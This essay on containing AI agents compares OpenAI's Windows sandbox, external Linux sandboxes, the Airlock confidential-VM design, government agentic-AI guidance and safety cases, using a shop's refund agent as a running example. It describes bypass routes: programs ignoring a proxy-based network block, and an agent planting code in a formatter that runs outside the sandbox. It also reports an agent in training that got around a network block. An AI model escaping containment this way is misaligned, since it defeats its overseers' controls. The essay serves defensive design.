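OpenAI's first prototype created a new identity for the sandbox and made Windows check that both the user and that identity had permission before a command could change a file. This restricted file changes well and didn't require administrator rights. The network restriction was much weaker. The prototype pointed the usual configuration variables at a dead address so that common tools would fail to connect. A program that ignored those variables could still get through, and plenty of harmless programs would have done so by accident.

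Windows Firewall could block connections properly, but OpenAI couldn't apply a rule to the agent's commands alone while they ran under the developer's own account. The current design therefore creates two extra Windows users, uses the firewall to block network access for one of them, and runs commands as one or the other. The developer has to give administrator approval during setup. OpenAI had wanted to avoid that, but decided a block that programs could ignore was too risky.

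OpenAI gave up some convenience to get a network limit it could enforce, much as someone who sees isolation as a requirement would. But according to its Windows documentation, it kept the weaker version as a fallback, so people who can't or won't approve the setup can still use the agent, with less protection.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for reading files. Its *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) explains that commands can by default read most of what the user can, because compilers and build tools depend on files all over the computer, and acknowledges that this may include configuration files with keys in them. OpenAI relies on the closed network to stop direct uploads and on the model's training to cover some of the remaining risks. One remaining danger is that the agent could add malicious code to a formatting tool in the project folder, which the developer's editor might then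 run outside the sandbox the next time she saved a file.

OpenAI also says it decided against a container or virtual machine because many developers have set up their laptops over years, and reproducing that setup elsewhere takes work. People willing to do that work have another option. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) in a separate Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and hosts the user has allowed. One of Willison's reasons was to make smaller, less capable models safer to use.

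### Airlock

All of these designs depend on software that the agent might attack. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent has already taken full control of its virtual machine and that the host computer's operating system can't be trusted either.

Their system, published in November 2026, uses two virtual machines. The processor keeps each machine's memory private from the other and from the host. The first machine runs the agent and has no network connection or disk of its own. The agent's file and network requests go through the second, the Airlock machine, which checks each request against the user's policy, adds credentials to the ones it approves and records what happened. An agent that controls everything in its own machine still can't read the credentials or change the records. If someone later breaks into the Airlock machine as well, people can still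 detect any change to earlier log entries using a copy of the log's history kept outside that machine.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested a prototype on a small development board that approximates the Arm hardware it needs. File operations and short network messages slowed by less than 15%. For large transfers, network throughput fell by 51–70% compared with a connection inside a single machine. The team argues that this matters little for typical agent tasks, which spend most of their time on other things. The system cannot yet run on ordinary Intel or AMD servers, because those companies would have to help adapt it.

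Airlock would make it very hard for the shop's agent to steal the payment key or contact an unlisted host. It would not prevent undeserved refunds, because its guarantees don't cover the misuse of services the user has authorized. The shop would still need the $50 and $2,000 limits in its refund service. Someone who sees isolation as overhead would also ask how likely a refund agent is to break out of an ordinary virtual machine. Airlock is much easier to justify for an agent that OpenAI is training to find security flaws.

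### What official guidance asks for

Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice in May 2026, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They tell organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Other recommendations match the stricter refund agent closely:

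- Give an agent the least access its task needs, and check its permission at each request instead of once at the start.
- Make the agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain.
- Separate high-risk agents from other systems, and don't let them write to their own logs.
- Have designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

One of their invented scenarios closely resembles the shop's. An organization lets an agent sort customer support requests and gives it broad access at startup. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling tool, uses permissions that the agent checked earlier but never rechecked, and moves on to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. In the stricter design, the refund service would check every request, so an old permission would not help, but the attacker could still collect up to $2,000 a day.

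The agencies still want organizations to assess risk by classifying actions according to impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also want organizations to expand an agent's access in stages as evaluations justify it, and to take access back after failures. These stages start from little access, whereas the designer who treated isolation as overhead gave her agent broad access from the start. Until standards mature, the agencies want organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

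Taken literally, the advice might rule out the refund agent, since customers' names, addresses and purchases are sensitive. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work. A web form with fixed rules could handle many refunds under $50 without the risk of a customer persuading an agent to pay twice.

### Containment in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators and companies use them in aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work toward because each new level of AI capability brings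 behavior that is hard to predict.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should test the sandbox as well as describe it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they should have models from the training run attack the sandbox, test every service the model could contact, and keep transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. These rules would give managers clear authority to stop a run, which nobody at OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack.

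The guidelines apply to training, not to agents that customers use, but the shop could still write a small safety case. Its main claim would be that the agent can't lose more than $6,000 over a weekend. That depends on four other claims: only the refund service has the payment key, the service enforces the limits, the support team can't change them, and someone will notice a problem by 9 a.m. on Monday. The shop can test the first three. Writing down the fourth helps the shop notice that it may be false when Monday is a public holiday. If nobody looks until Tuesday, the agent can lose $8,000. The shop could have someone check on holidays, or make the refund service stop after it has paid out $6,000 without a person's approval.

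A safety case doesn't require a fixed ceiling. The overhead designer could base one on her estimates, with the test results as evidence. She would have to state the estimates, though, and other people could then question them.

OpenAI relies more on isolation during training than during deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that the company trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and an outer network boundary, because it can't yet rely on their alignment. As the models get more access during deployment, the company relies more on alignment and other controls. OpenAI adds that the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone isn't enough for highly capable models.

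Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter environments have brought significant costs and delays to research, and an estimated 20% more computing for the model activity that OpenAI monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. After an agent in training got around the network block in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company can now halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Someone who sees isolation as overhead could defend all of this if the expected harm is large enough, but few companies would accept an 11-day halt to protect a refund agent.

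### Choosing between the designs

Broad access is easiest to defend when people can undo what the agent does, as Lampson argued. The shop can sometimes recover a wrong refund, but it can't recall an email that contains another customer's address. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that an agent removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse it, apparently in the gym-booking incident that CoSAI described.

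That customer hadn't agreed to let the agent act, and the agent's user lost nothing when she lost her place. In such cases, a fixed limit that someone else controls is safer. The shop can reasonably risk its own $30,000 but not its customers' addresses.

The design also depends on whether the shop can measure the risk. The agent issues about 25,550 refunds a year, so if 1% are wrong, the shop will have around 255 mistakes to study. It can use them to set the limit on each refund and adjust it every few months. The shop can't set the limit on lookups this way, because even one leak of its whole order database would be too many, and it will probably never have a second to learn from. Any estimate of that risk would be mostly guesswork, so the limit on lookups should not depend on one.

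Exceptions make sense when the people who grant them can judge what they are approving. Anthropic considers it a failure to burden experts with too much friction or to trust non-experts with decisions they can't evaluate. A support employee can tell whether a broken lamp deserves a $70 refund, but probably not whether it is safe to let the agent contact a new website.

The conditions at this shop favor a mixed design. Support staff could approve individual refunds above a limit that the shop calculates. The finance director would control the daily total, because a mistake there could cost far more than one refund. Nobody on the support team could open the network or widen the order lookups, however well the agent had behaved.

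The conditions can also favor different designs. An experienced developer may be very good at judging commands and have thousands of customers' records on her laptop. Her skill is a stronger reason to let her approve changes to her own project than to let her approve uploads, because she may still click too quickly after fifty prompts, and a mistaken upload would harm her customers.
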